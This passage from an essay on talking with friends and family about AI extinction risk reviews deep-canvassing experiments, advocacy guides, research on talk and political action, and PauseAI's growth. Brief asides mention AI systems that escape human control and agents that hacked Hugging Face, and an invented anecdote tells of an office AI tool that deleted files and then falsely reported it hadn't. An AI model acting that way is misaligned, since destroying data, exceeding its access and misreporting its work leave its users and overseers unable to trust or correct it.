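3. The canvasser asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion when they really needed it.
4. The canvasser asks further questions, so that voters work out for themselves what these stories imply about immigrants and say it aloud.
5. The canvasser corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support the policy.
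6. The canvasser asks whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

This takes about ten minutes. The canvasser shows interest throughout and doesn't criticize anything the voter says, even if it is hostile to immigrants.

The method rests on a theory that people resist persuasion because changing their minds means admitting they were wrong and can feel like being manipulated. A voter told that immigrants are a small share of the population can reply that they still compete for jobs, but a story is harder to argue with. Voters also have no persuader to resist when they reach a conclusion themselves.

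The groups spent about six weeks trying out scripts. They dropped a question about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because canvassers felt it did less to help voters understand immigrants' experience.

### The retracted study and the Miami experiment

According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after Californians voted for Proposition 8, which banned same-sex marriage. In late 2014, graduate student Michael LaCour and political scientist Donald Green reported in *Science* that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters much warmer toward gay people for more than a year.

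David Broockman and Joshua Kalla were impressed and planned a study to extend the result. *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*, by Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015), describes how the result was discredited. In May 2015, fewer people answered the pilot survey than LaCour's figures had led them to expect, so they contacted the survey firm they thought he had used. The firm knew nothing about the project and had never employed the person they asked for.

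They then went back to LaCour's data, in which voters rated their feelings toward gay people on a scale from 0 to 100. The first round of ratings was statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey, although LaCour's voters supposedly all came from Los Angeles County. Real respondents also tend to cluster on answers such as 50, but LaCour's did so only in the first round. Anyone could have made a nearly identical dataset by taking a sample from the national survey and adding random noise.

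Green asked *Science* to retract the paper, and it did so on May 28. LaCour had admitted falsifying some details of the study, including how he collected the data, according to Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016). He denied the accusations but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed, PBS reported. He also admitted that the $793,000 in research grants he had claimed did not exist, according to Bartlett's *The Unraveling of Michael LaCour* (2015).

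Broockman and Kalla went on to run their own experiment in Miami, where the county had just passed a law protecting transgender people from discrimination. They invited 68,378 registered voters to take a survey that seemed unrelated to canvassing. They randomly assigned the 1,825 respondents to receive a visit about either transgender people or recycling. Fifty-six canvassers spoke with 501 of these voters in June 2015.

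The recycling visit was a placebo. People who are home and willing to open the door may differ from everyone else, so comparing them with all the voters who got no visit would be misleading. Because canvassers visited both groups, the researchers could compare the people who opened the door in each group.

Voters who talked about transgender people and about their own experiences of being judged for being different felt about 10 points warmer toward transgender people, on a 100-point scale, than the recycling group did. The difference in attitudes lasted at least three months. For comparison, Americans' average warmth toward gay men and lesbians rose by 8.5 points between 1998 and 2012.

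The evidence on support for the law was weaker. The first two follow-up surveys found no difference, and a difference appeared only after the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question. They had recorded their reasons for the change before running that survey, and it is plausible that many voters hadn't known the word. Still, the result is less convincing because it depended on the new wording.

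### Stories and arguments

The Miami conversations mixed stories, arguments and basic information, so nobody could tell which had changed people's minds. Kalla and Broockman separated the stories from the rest in the 2018 immigration experiment. One group of voters got the full conversation, a second got it without the exchange of stories, and a third got a placebo. The canvassers reached 2,374 people in Tennessee and California. The table gives the results of this experiment, the Miami experiment and two others in standard deviations.

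| Subject and place | What the canvassers used | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transgender people, Miami | Both people's stories, a video and arguments | 0.16 |
| Immigrants, Tennessee and California | Both people's stories and arguments | 0.08 |
| Immigrants, Tennessee and California | Arguments without stories | 0.02 |
| Transgender people, four cities | Both people's stories, a video and arguments | 0.08 |
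| Transgender people, four cities | A stranger's story on video and arguments | 0.08 |
| Transgender people, same four areas, by phone | Both people's stories and arguments | 0.04 |

The effect of 0.02 is too small to distinguish from zero. The full conversation still had an effect about four and a half months later, despite a midterm election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly attacked unauthorized immigrants. The full conversation was also longer (an average of 11 minutes, compared with 5), but length probably doesn't explain the difference. In the four-city experiment, conversations in which people told their own stories were longer than those with only the video but worked no better.

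An effect of 0.08 is small. On average, the full conversation raised the share of pro-immigrant policies that a voter strongly supported from 29% to 33%. At that rate, canvassers need about 25 conversations, or more than four and a half hours of talking, to gain one more strong supporter of a typical policy. Kalla and Broockman warn that a campaign would need very many conversations to shift public opinion. These averages include people who opened the door and then declined to talk. Among people who started the conversation, the estimated effect was 0.12, which is probably the better guide for someone whose friends are willing to talk.

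The story can come from a stranger on video, so listeners may not have to reveal anything about themselves. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) distinguishes three ways of using stories and finds support for "perspective-getting", or hearing about another person's experience.

Listening seems to help persuade people less than its reputation suggests. *Listen for a change?*, by Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, tested whether people are easier to persuade when they feel listened to. Nearly 1,500 Americans took part in ten-minute video conversations, according to Hebrew University of Jerusalem's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*. *Being a 'good listener' won't help you change another person's mind* reports that attentive, nonjudgmental listening made people less defensive and gave them a better opinion of the person listening, but didn't make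 that person's message more persuasive. Being liked may be reason enough for someone to listen to their brother, though it does little for a canvasser who will never see the voter again.

### Why ordinary campaigning persuades so few people

Deep canvassing looks more impressive when compared with the usual campaign methods. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. Their best estimate is that mail, phone calls and doorstep visits have no effect on which candidate Americans choose in a general election. Campaigns can still get their own supporters to vote.

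Campaign contact months before an election often changed people's minds, but the effect wore off before they voted. Kalla and Broockman argue that by election day voters have heard all the arguments they care to remember, and that most can follow their party. In primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't rely on party labels, contact did persuade people.

On this account, as long as the political parties don't take clear sides on AI, a conversation about it is more like one about a ballot measure, and arguments may change people's minds. If one party adopted the fear of extinction and the other rejected it, most people could take their view from their party, and a friend's arguments would probably matter much less.

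### From prejudice to a disputed forecast

Deep canvassers try to change how people feel about a group and how they think the law should treat it. Compassion is a good reason to change your mind about that. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a factual question, and people's feelings aren't evidence either way. An immigrant's story is also evidence of what immigrants' lives are like, but nobody can describe living through human extinction. The closest true stories are about job losses, scams or chatbots that misbehave, and a listener can take these seriously without expecting anything worse.

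Kalla and Broockman see this difficulty with climate change. They call it an open question whether their method would work on topics where personal stories are harder to share and elicit, and they mention a door-to-door experiment on abortion that failed to persuade people. The climate experiments described earlier don't settle the question. Most tested other things, and McGrath's program, which came closest to this style of conversation, had no comparison group.

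The disappointing result for arguments may not carry over to AI either. By autumn 2018, Americans had been hearing about immigration for years, and many had firm opinions to defend. Someone who has barely thought about AI catastrophe has less to defend and may never have heard the main argument. Deep canvassing was designed for people who resist changing their minds, and a relative who doesn't know much may need an explanation more than a technique. The Harvard result fits this, since newcomers in that audience changed their views most after a talk that consisted largely of arguments.

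Unlike relatives, canvassers also have training and a tested script. The skill seems learnable, though, since those in the immigration experiment were 25 years old on average and had never done this kind of work before. Canvassers also have no history with the people they talk to. A father who has argued with his daughter about politics for ten years may hear a friendly question from her as the start of another argument. But she can try again next month, and she already knows which of his experiences are relevant.

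### What the guides recommend

The Center for AI Safety advises readers to start from shared values, avoid jargon, point to real incidents, say how they became interested in the subject and listen before they speak. *Talking to friends and the public*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for regulation of the most dangerous AI, gives similar advice and adds expert quotations and comparisons with nuclear reactors, bridges and aircraft. *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, a post on the forum LessWrong, focuses more on finding out which facts or arguments the other person is missing. Its writer claims to be good at convincing people but gives no measurements.

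| Advice | Who gives it | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listen first | All three | Video conversations with and without attentive listening | A better opinion of the speaker, but no more persuasion |
| Start from shared values | Center for AI Safety, ControlAI | The question about compassion | Worked as part of the full conversation, but not tested alone |
| Tell a personal story | Center for AI Safety | Conversations with and without stories | Stories made the difference |
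| Give arguments and expert opinion | ControlAI, the LessWrong post | Arguments without stories | No detectable effect |
| Prepare rebuttals | ControlAI | Correcting misconceptions, as part of the arguments | No detectable effect |

The guides' advice is less similar to deep canvassing than it appears in the table. The Center for AI Safety suggests explaining what first got you worried, perhaps an article or an expert's warning, whereas the canvassers told stories about people the policy would affect. A story about reading an alarming article is mostly about the speaker, so there is little reason to expect it to work as well as a story about an immigrant did.

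Shared values also help less in conversations about AI. A voter who remembers someone's compassion has a reason to show immigrants the same compassion. The Center for AI Safety's example of a shared value is that everyone wants technology to be reliable. But people who disagree about AI catastrophe mostly disagree about whether future systems will escape human control, and agreeing that this would be bad doesn't settle whether it will happen.

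The reasons for listening also differ. Canvassers are supposed to be curious about voters' honest experience, whatever it is. The LessWrong post assumes that someone who doesn't expect AI to kill everyone is probably unaware of some fact or argument, and that you listen to find out which. This may well make an explanation clearer, but it makes little allowance for the other person having a good objection. People can also usually tell when someone is only waiting to correct them.

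ControlAI's *Handling Common Reactions* offers replies to skeptics. For people who think AI catastrophe sounds like science fiction, it lists predictions that proved wrong, such as an astronomer's claim in 1901 that practical flying machines were impossible. These examples show that experts can be wrong to dismiss a technology, but not that AI is dangerous. A skeptic could answer with an equally long list of predicted disasters that never happened.

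Wilson, who wrote the forum post calling for a mass movement, often heard that objection from his friends and family. They told him that people always expect new technology to cause catastrophes and it never does. He replied that no law of nature guarantees that humans will pull through, and that the world had reduced nuclear risks because so many people worried about them. He thought both replies helped with some people, but that telling people to worry because experts do worked on fewer. Overall, he was struck by how hard it was to persuade anyone.

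### An invented conversation

In an invented example, Priya raises AI with her father, who says it sounds like science fiction. She tells him leading researchers are worried. He says experts also worried about computers crashing in the year 2000. She says that was different, because programmers fixed the problem in time. "Then they'll fix this one," he says. Her point about the programmers was good, but he took it as a reason not to worry.

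In another version, she asks whether a computer system has ever made a decision about him that nobody could explain. He tells her his bank locked his account for a week and no one at the branch could override it. She listens to the whole story, then says an AI tool at her office deleted some files and reported that it hadn't. "What would you want to be in place before something like that ran the power grid?" she asks. He says someone would have to be able to switch it off. She tells him that some researchers doubt this will always be possible, that others think this worry is exaggerated, and that she finds the doubters more convincing.

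The second conversation goes better because he has described a worry of his own and she has told him something relevant to it. The questions have made him more willing to hear the argument about extinction, but a locked bank account gives him no reason to believe that extinction is likely. If she wants him to take that claim seriously, she will have to explain the argument for it at some point.

### Wilson's test of short explainers

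In a small experiment, Wilson also asked 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and relatives and the rest recruited online, to read one of four short texts about the dangers of AI and say how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks. Of those who read an explainer on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every domain), 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned, and 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. The explainer, which takes about three minutes to read, compares humanity to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no reliable way to spot the dishonest applicants.

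Each text had 25 readers, so 52% is 13 people. Wilson didn't measure anyone's concern before they read, and he had no control group that read about something else. People who have just read a warning can easily guess the expected answer when asked how much more worried it made them. Wilson's friends also had a reason to be kind; in his acknowledgments, he thanks them for listening to him for months and says some may have been "too polite to tell me to stop".

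Wilson also misreads an effect size of 0.228 (Cohen's f) as evidence that the texts had a moderate effect on people's concern. Cohen's f measures how much the four texts differed from one another, so it would be zero if all four had raised concern equally. The differences weren't statistically significant, so the experiment can't show which text was best. It does suggest that people will read three minutes of argument about AI catastrophe without dismissing it, which is a reason to offer a hesitant friend something short to read. A better test would measure concern before reading and a month after, and give half the readers an unrelated text.

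### Whether this is manipulation

Someone who learns that their friend's questions came from a persuasion guide may feel used, and the research gives them some grounds for it. Kalla and Broockman explain that stories work partly because people argue back less, enter "a less critical state of mind" and don't notice an attempt to persuade them. Canvassers also hope that voters will state the desired conclusion themselves and come to see it as their own.

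Defenders can reply that deep canvassers are fairly open about what they are doing. They explain their own views, give arguments, and ask voters whether the conversation changed their minds. Voters can disagree or close the door. Someone who has never considered what an immigrant's life is like is missing something relevant, and a true story supplies it. Statistics aren't neutral either, since the speaker chooses those too.

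That defense is convincing for immigration and less so for AI. A listener judging how likely a catastrophe is needs to think critically. The method would also work as well for a false forecast as for a true one. A friend who used stories to lower someone's guard about AI risk might be right about the danger without having given them a good reason to believe in it.

The best rule on this is in the LessWrong post, which advises readers to use only valid arguments, admit when they are unsure and take back anything that turns out to be inaccurate. The writer's reasons are partly practical, since AI companies have more money than campaigners and would therefore win a contest of misleading arguments. The post also advises answering the question the other person actually asked.

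Some of the other advice fits that rule poorly. For skeptics, ControlAI recommends a "bridging technique", in which the speaker acknowledges an objection and then moves to a core message. Politicians do this in interviews, and it lets the speaker avoid answering the objection. *How to Talk About AI Safety*, a shorter guide from the Center for AI Safety, says that reassurance combined with concrete action "makes the topic feel solvable, not hopeless". The research on fear suggests that hope does help people act, but a friend also deserves to know whether the problem really is solvable.

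A simple check is whether the speaker would be comfortable explaining the method to the listener. Priya could tell her father that she asked about the bank to help him see why loss of control worries her, and he probably wouldn't mind. She would find it harder to admit that she picked the story to stop him arguing. He can't walk away from his daughter as easily as from a canvasser, so she should also give him an easy way to change the subject.

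## From talk to political action

If Priya's father comes to share her worry about AI, he may still do nothing about it. Campaigners need some of the people they persuade to vote, join a group or contact a politician. Surveys have often found that people who discuss politics with those around them are also more politically active. Almost all of this research covers elections and community groups, so it provides little evidence about calls to legislators and none about AI.

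The correlation is weak evidence that talk leads to action. The activity may come first, since someone who volunteers for a candidate will start talking about the campaign. Active people may also choose friends who enjoy discussing politics, or an interest in politics may cause both the talk and the activity. Suppose that 50 people out of 100 are keen on politics, and that 80% of them talk about it and 60% are active. Of the other 50, 20% talk and 10% are active. Within each group, people who talk are no more likely to be active than people who don't. Half of all the talkers will still be active, compared with a fifth of the people who don't talk, even though talking made no one active.

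### College roommates

Klofstad (2009), in *The Lasting Effect of Civic Talk on Civic Participation*, dealt with part of this problem by studying roommates who hadn't chosen each other. The University of Wisconsin–Madison assigned first-year students to dormitory rooms by lottery. Klofstad surveyed students soon after they arrived in 2003, the following spring, and in 2007. He asked how often they discussed politics and current events with their roommate, and compared those who did so more than average with those who did so less.

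He measured how active the students were in seven kinds of organization, including charities, student government, newspapers and debating clubs. At the end of the first year, students who talked more scored 2.9 on average, and similar students who talked less scored 2.1, a difference of 38%. In the fourth year the scores were 3.6 and 3.0, a difference of 20%.

The percentages are large mainly because most students did very little. The first-year difference is 0.8 points, less than the one point a student could gain by going from "not at all active" to "not very active" in one kind of organization. Being very active in high school made a bigger difference than talking to a roommate did.

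The effect lasted, apparently because people who start taking part tend to continue. When Klofstad took first-year activity into account, the fourth-year effect of talk fell by about half and was no longer statistically significant. Klofstad's *Talking About Politics Boosts Civic Participation* reports that students who had talked politics with their roommates were still more active in 2012. If conversations about AI worked like this, counting only what listeners did in the next few weeks would understate the value of those conversations.

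However, students still chose how much to talk about politics, since the lottery determined only whom they lived with. Those who had been active in high school talked about it more. Klofstad corrected for this by comparing students who were alike on 109 characteristics recorded before the conversations, such as their earlier activities and attitudes. This reduced the first-year effect from 45% to 38%. Differences he didn't measure could account for some of the remaining effect.

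The fourth-year result is also less certain than the first. It was statistically significant only at the 10% level, a lenient standard, and more than 40% of the students hadn't answered the 2007 survey, so Klofstad used a statistical method to fill in their answers. Only 23% of eligible students had completed both of the first-year surveys.

A better comparison would use what the roommates were like before they met, which the lottery did randomize. Strother, Piston and colleagues did something similar for political views in *College roommates have a modest but significant influence*, and found that students moved toward their roommate's ideology during their first year. Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez studied whether randomly assigned roommates affect each other's voting. According to the summary of their work in PoliSciData's *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents*, the effects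 varied by gender. Together these studies make it likely that the people we live with influence our politics, but one talk over dinner is much less exposure than a year of living with someone.

Klofstad also found that talk increased activity only among students who were already inclined to take part. This fits Fine's experiment, in which climate activists' acquaintances felt more able to make a difference after a conversation but took no more action than the control groups. Talk may mainly prompt people who are already close to acting.

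### Two voters in one house

Nickerson (2008), in *Is Voting Contagious?*, had more control over who influenced whom. In two experiments, canvassers visited homes with two registered voters and gave whoever answered the door either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch about recycling. Nickerson then compared the other voters' turnout between the two groups.

In both experiments, 60% of the increased propensity to vote passed from the person who answered the door to their housemate. If the appeal made the first person 10 percentage points more likely to vote, the housemate would become 6 points more likely to. Since the canvassers chose at random which homes heard the appeal, neither friendship nor a shared interest in politics can explain the result.

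As Klofstad points out, the experiments don't show that conversation was the cause. One person may have mentioned the canvasser's visit, or the other may simply have gone along to the polling station. Voting also spreads unusually easily from one person to another, because both know the date and have already registered. A call to a legislator has no fixed day, and most people have probably never made one.

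Influence may also weaken quickly outside the home. Dahlgaard's *How voter mobilization from short text messages travels* describes a 2012 experiment by Sinclair and colleagues in which the effect of letters about voting spread within households but not detectably between them. Another 2012 experiment did find effects among friends. So Nickerson's 60% is best treated as an upper limit on how much of an effect one friend passes to another.

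### Conversations with people who disagree

Worried people who only talk to each other won't spread concern very far, but talking to people who disagree may make them less likely to act politically. Political scientists have suspected since the 1940 Ohio study that voters with conflicting loyalties hesitate to take part. Early researchers guessed at these conflicts from people's social position, assuming, for example, that a Catholic businessman heard from Democrats at church and Republicans at work. Later analyses didn't support the theory, and interest in it faded.

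Mutz (2002), in *The Consequences of Cross-Cutting Networks for Political Participation*, revived it by asking people whom they actually talked to. In a 1996 survey, 780 Americans described more than 1,700 of the people they talked with. Those who talked more about politics with people who held opposing views (cross-cutting talk) were less likely to say they would vote. In a separate 1992 survey, people with more cross-cutting talk had also done less to help a campaign and taken longer to choose a candidate.

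Mutz suggested two reasons. Hearing good arguments on both sides may leave people too ambivalent to act. People with friends on both sides may also avoid taking a side because doing so would annoy some of them.

Mutz first tested whether ambivalence explained the lower participation. People who felt similarly about the main candidates were less active, but accounting for this only slightly reduced the effect of talking with people who disagreed with them in most of her comparisons. Among people who said they avoided political arguments, such talk went with a much lower intention to vote, but it made almost no difference among everyone else. Ambivalence also rose with such talk mainly among people who disliked conflict. Mutz concluded that people withdraw mostly to protect their relationships.

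If Mutz is right, someone who starts a debate about extinction at dinner could leave a conflict-averse relative less willing to do anything about AI, even if the relative partly agrees. But she surveyed each person only once. Active people may have made like-minded friends through their activism, which would produce the same pattern. Mutz thought this was a plausible explanation for campaign work but not for voting, since people don't make friends by voting.

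Mutz has since changed her interpretation. In 2020 she repeated the 1996 survey with the same questions, and she reported the results in *The persistence of cross-cutting discussion in a politicized public sphere* (Mutz, 2025). People whose contacts mostly disagreed with them were again less likely to vote. This time she also counted allies and opponents separately. Having more like-minded people to talk to predicted more voting, but the number of opponents made no statistically significant difference. She writes that in the original study she had overlooked how much like-minded talk matters.

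Other research hasn't settled whether exposure to disagreement reduces political participation. *A meta-analysis of the effects of cross-cutting exposure on political participation*, by Matthes, Knoll and colleagues, pooled 48 studies with more than 70,000 participants. In *What we were reading*, the political scientist Kai Arzheimer sums up the result as insufficient evidence for either a positive or a negative effect. *All the news that you don't like*, a study of Facebook, found that people who saw more news they disagreed with were more active. That link was stronger when the news came from acquaintances and strangers, and wasn't significant when it came from people close to them.

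A friendly disagreement about AI is therefore unlikely to put anyone off politics. The greater difficulty is that spreading concern and getting people to act require different conversations. A skeptical brother may have the most to learn about the danger, but a friend who already worries is much more likely to call an elected official, especially if someone else does it with them.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

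In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill" on taxes and spending. PauseAI says that its volunteers and others contacted their senators, asking them to remove it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

The Senate did what the callers asked, but it is hard to show that the calls were the reason. PauseAI's account doesn't give the number of calls or identify a senator who changed position because of them. The callers also had powerful allies, including many state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors, who opposed the moratorium because they wanted to keep their states' power to make laws. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican who had negotiated a compromise version, abandoned it shortly before the vote.

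The lopsided vote makes the effect of the calls harder to detect. Almost all senators voted to remove the moratorium, so those who got many calls must have voted the same way as those who got few. Even Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. If the calls mattered, they probably did so earlier, by helping to convince a few undecided senators that the moratorium was unpopular.

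A campaign could get better evidence from a closer vote, such as one on an AI bill in a state legislature. The campaign could list the undecided legislators, choose half of them at random, and ask supporters in their districts to call them. If the legislators who got calls voted for the bill more often than the others, the calls would be the likely reason.

PauseAI has a somewhat more direct result from Britain, where 60 politicians signed its open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. PauseAI asked them to sign, so its part in the outcome is clearer. But signing a letter is much less risky for a politician than voting against their party. The same newsletter mentions that AI lobbyists planned to spend more than $100 million fighting regulation, so politicians hear from the other side too.

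### September 2026 and the midterms

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, was watching his daughter play field hockey on a Thursday in September 2026 when two parents came over and asked him about AI, "What is going on?" The Wall Street Journal had published the departing Anthropic researcher's warning two days earlier. Gottheimer heard such questions repeatedly that week, and many people sent him the article, according to the Journal's report, carried by the Hindustan Times.

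This is close to what campaigners hope for, since ordinary people took their worry straight to a lawmaker. But Gottheimer, who co-chairs a House commission on AI, had already introduced bills to increase oversight of the technology. The parents may have shown him that voters cared more than he had thought, which could lead him to spend more time on the subject. The same question would probably have mattered more to a member of Congress with no position on AI.

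Some of the questions came from other lawmakers. A legislator who knows the subject can act as an opinion leader for colleagues who don't, much as well-informed neighbors did in the studies of the 1940s. So the parents may have influenced more than one vote, though the report doesn't show that they did.

We also can't tell from the story how common such contacts were. Some parents at a school game happened to know a congressman, and a reporter heard about it. Tallies of calls and emails to several congressional offices in the weeks before and after the warning would be far better evidence. Even those would need some interpretation, because they wouldn't separate people who were reacting to an article from people whose friends persuaded them to call.

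Americans elect a new House and about a third of the Senate on November 3, 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March, and the results give some idea of how AI might figure in the campaign. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* reports that two thirds of respondents thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans.

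Democrats and Republicans differ on AI regulation, although ScienceBlog describes the gap between them as almost nothing. In its own figures, they were 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. The gap was 65 points on whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI better than Donald Trump, compared with 75 for immigration and 76 for inflation. AI is less partisan than those issues, but people still judge it partly by who is in charge.

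Majorities in both parties give candidates a reason to promise regulation. But the survey took place months before the September alarm, and people who agree that the government has done too little may not choose a candidate over it. The main obstacle is still that voters rank AI low, as Trippenbach and colleagues point out. To see whether the alarm has changed this, a pollster would have to ask voters which issues will decide their vote, without mentioning AI first. A worried person who wants to influence the election could ask local candidates where they stand on AI and tell friends what they said.

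### From twenty conversations to a phone call

A rough calculation shows what the advice to talk might achieve. Suppose a worried person talks about AI with twenty adults and asks each of them to call their representative. The expected number of extra calls is

20 × w × c × (1 + h)

Here w is the share of listeners who are strongly worried when the conversation ends, and c is how much the conversation raises the chance that one of those listeners will call. h is the average number of extra calls by people who live with a listener, for each call the listener makes. The calculation assumes that nobody calls unless they are strongly worried or live with someone who is.

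About a third of Americans gave a strong answer in the autumn polls on AI and human survival. Rounding this up to 35% and adding 5 points for people the conversation convinces, slightly more than deep canvassers achieved with strangers, gives a w of 40%. For h, Nickerson's 60% is a sensible maximum, and half of that, 30%, is a reasonable guess because calling is less of a habit than voting. The 2% for c is an assumption, because none of the studies described here measured how often people call a legislator after a friend asks them to.

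With these values, the result is 20 × 0.40 × 0.02 × 1.3 ≈ 0.21 calls, or about one call for every hundred conversations. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Main value | Lower and higher values | Expected extra calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listeners who end up strongly worried (w) | 40% | 20% and 60% | 0.10 and 0.31 |
| Increase in the chance that a worried listener calls (c) | 2% | 0.2% and 20% | 0.02 and 2.08 |
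| Extra calls by housemates, per listener's call (h) | 0.3 | 0 and 0.6 | 0.16 and 0.26 |

The result depends most on the chance that a worried listener calls. Varying that chance across its range changes the result a hundredfold, while varying the share of listeners who are worried changes it about threefold. The range is wide because nobody knows the true figure. Fine's result suggests that it could be close to zero. It could also be near 20% if the speaker chooses a friend who is already alarmed, finds the phone number and sits with them while they call.

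Persuading more people would add few calls. If the conversations convinced 10% of listeners instead of 5%, the expected number of calls would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23, because most of the people who might call were already worried. Doubling the chance that a worried listener calls would double the expected number to 0.42. Guides to talking about AI mostly explain how to convince people, but someone who wants calls should put more effort into asking for them.

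The speaker can also call, which takes a few minutes and guarantees one call, about five times the number estimated to result from all twenty conversations. It makes sense to call first and then tell friends about it, which also shows them how easy it is.

Most people who follow the advice would see no result. With the main values, there is about an 85% chance that none of their twenty listeners will call.

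The estimate leaves out some possible benefits, since listeners may also vote differently, take up the subject months later or talk to other people. If each conversation led to half a new one on average, as in the invented chain at the start, the number of conversations would double and so would the expected calls, to about 0.42. The estimate also leaves out listeners whom the conversation puts off and whether a call changes what a legislator does.

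The effect of a call probably depends on how many others arrive with it. If a thousand people each had twenty conversations, the main values give about 208 extra calls. Spread evenly over the 435 House districts, that is fewer than one call for every two representatives, and none of them would notice. The staff of a single office probably would notice if all 208 calls came in the week before a close vote.

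## Local groups and organizing through friends

Local groups can coordinate their members' calls to a legislator so that they arrive together, which people who worry about AI separately can't do. Of the groups open to people with no technical training, PauseAI is the easiest to study, because its organizers have published their guides, some of their numbers and long exchanges with critics. Almost all of this material is the organizers' own account of the group. The research on why people join groups and stay in them covers voting, civil rights and other campaigns, not AI.

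### A month in a PauseAI group

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in 2023, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. PauseAI is now a federation in which local groups belong to national ones, most of them run by volunteers. A small international team, PauseAI Global, provides flyers, coaching and small grants, and can withdraw a national group's right to use the name. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders.

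In its guide for organizers, PauseAI recommends meeting for about an hour, anywhere from weekly to monthly. Volunteers report what they have done since the last meeting, discuss priorities and say what they will do before the next. Between meetings they might hand out flyers, write to a newspaper, screen a documentary or visit a politician's office. PauseAI also suggests drinks, shared meals and game nights, because members who like each other work better together. PauseAI UK asks its local groups to give a standard talk on AI risk to many audiences, get members to meet their member of parliament (MP), and fill transport to protests.

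Organizers are supposed to ask a newcomer to do something specific soon, such as come to a welcome meeting at the library at seven tomorrow. They then meet the newcomer one-on-one, find out what kind of work appeals to them and agree on a role and a next step. The guide's sample plan for an American group includes 50 phone calls to Congress. At the earlier estimate of one extra call per hundred conversations, prompting that many calls would take about 5,000 conversations. Ten members who each call their representative and both senators twice would make 60 calls.

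PauseAI US wants local leaders who can give five to ten hours a week. Ordinary members give far less. In spring 2026, PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who spent more than three hours a month on behind-the-scenes work, and perhaps 100 who fairly reliably came to events when asked. Most people could give an evening or two a month, but each group also needs someone willing to do much more.

### Growth from 2023 to late 2026

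PauseAI's first protests were tiny. Two people attended the first British one in 2023, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. That October, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* announced protests in seven places in six countries. Attendance in London jumped most in February 2026, when PauseAI UK marched with a new group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* puts the peak crowd at 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day.

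The later figures in the table come from PauseAI's newsletters, including *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*, from Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, and from News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). The last of these covers a march to Downing Street on November 21.

| Date | Countries with a national group | People involved | London protest |
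|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | – | 2 at the first |
| Summer 2025 | – | – | A few dozen |
| September 2025 | 13 | More than 600 members | – |
| November 2025 | 15 | – | – |
| February 2026 | – | – | About 300, with Pull the Plug |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | About 200 applications to volunteer a month | – |
| September 2026 | – | 681 volunteer sign-ups in one week | No count found |
| October 2026 | 17 | – | – |
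| November 2026 | – | – | "Hundreds" |

Counts of people involved measure different levels of commitment. In an undated list of achievements, PauseAI reports more than 2,000 accounts on its Discord chat server but only about 100 volunteers. Foot writes that "tens of thousands" signed up to the campaign in September 2026 but doesn't explain what they signed. Signing up presumably took less commitment than volunteering, since the busiest week brought 681 volunteers.

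Most of the recent growth followed the news. In June, PauseAI received fewer than 50 applications a week. Sign-ups rose to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, then to 681 in the week Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with his warning. PauseAI UK says persuading the public isn't what it does best, and it expects progress in AI to bring worried people to it, partly because its name is easy to find.

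Its director, Joseph Miller, estimated very roughly that the size of its protests had doubled every seven months. A critic noted that about half of the February marchers had come with Pull the Plug. Growth from the 20 or so people the critic counted in November 2023 to 300 in February 2026 is 3.9 doublings in 27 months, or one every seven months. Counting only half of the February marchers, or 150 people, gives 2.9 doublings, or one every nine months. Miller replied that 150 was too low because many marchers supported both groups, and that he hadn't meant the seven-month figure to be precise. At his rate, the November 2026 march would have drawn about 700 people. The description "hundreds" is consistent with both 700 and 300.

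### Recruiting friends

Relational organizing means recruiting and mobilizing people through those they already know. PauseAI recommends it in its guide, reasoning that the best volunteers are often friends, classmates and coworkers. In the week after Coxon's resignation, Maxime Fournes, a former AI engineer and the chief executive of PauseAI Global, urged readers of *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything* to take friends and family to protests.

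Researchers have tested organizing through friends mainly on voting. Donald Green and Oliver McClellan worked on a 2019 pilot of a program called Turnout Nation. Volunteer "captains" listed friends, relatives and neighbors, and a random draw decided which of them the captain would encourage to vote. Turnout was about 13 percentage points higher among the people the captains encouraged. Aaron Schein and colleagues studied a phone app that helped people text their friends before the 2018 midterm elections, and estimated that the texts raised turnout by about 8 points. These effects are large for turnout research, where a letter or call from a stranger often adds a point or two at most.

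Random assignment makes the comparison fair among people on the lists, but it can't show what would happen if a campaign told everyone to contact their friends. The captains had volunteered to press people they knew, and they presumably listed people who would tolerate it. Someone who dreads raising politics with friends would probably do worse. The app's users also chose whom to text, and the researchers had to match phone contacts to public voting records, which is error-prone.

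Asking a friend to come to a meeting about AI is also a bigger request than asking them to vote. If an invitation to a first meeting worked as well as the captains' encouragement did, which is probably optimistic, a member would need to invite about eight friends for one extra person to come.

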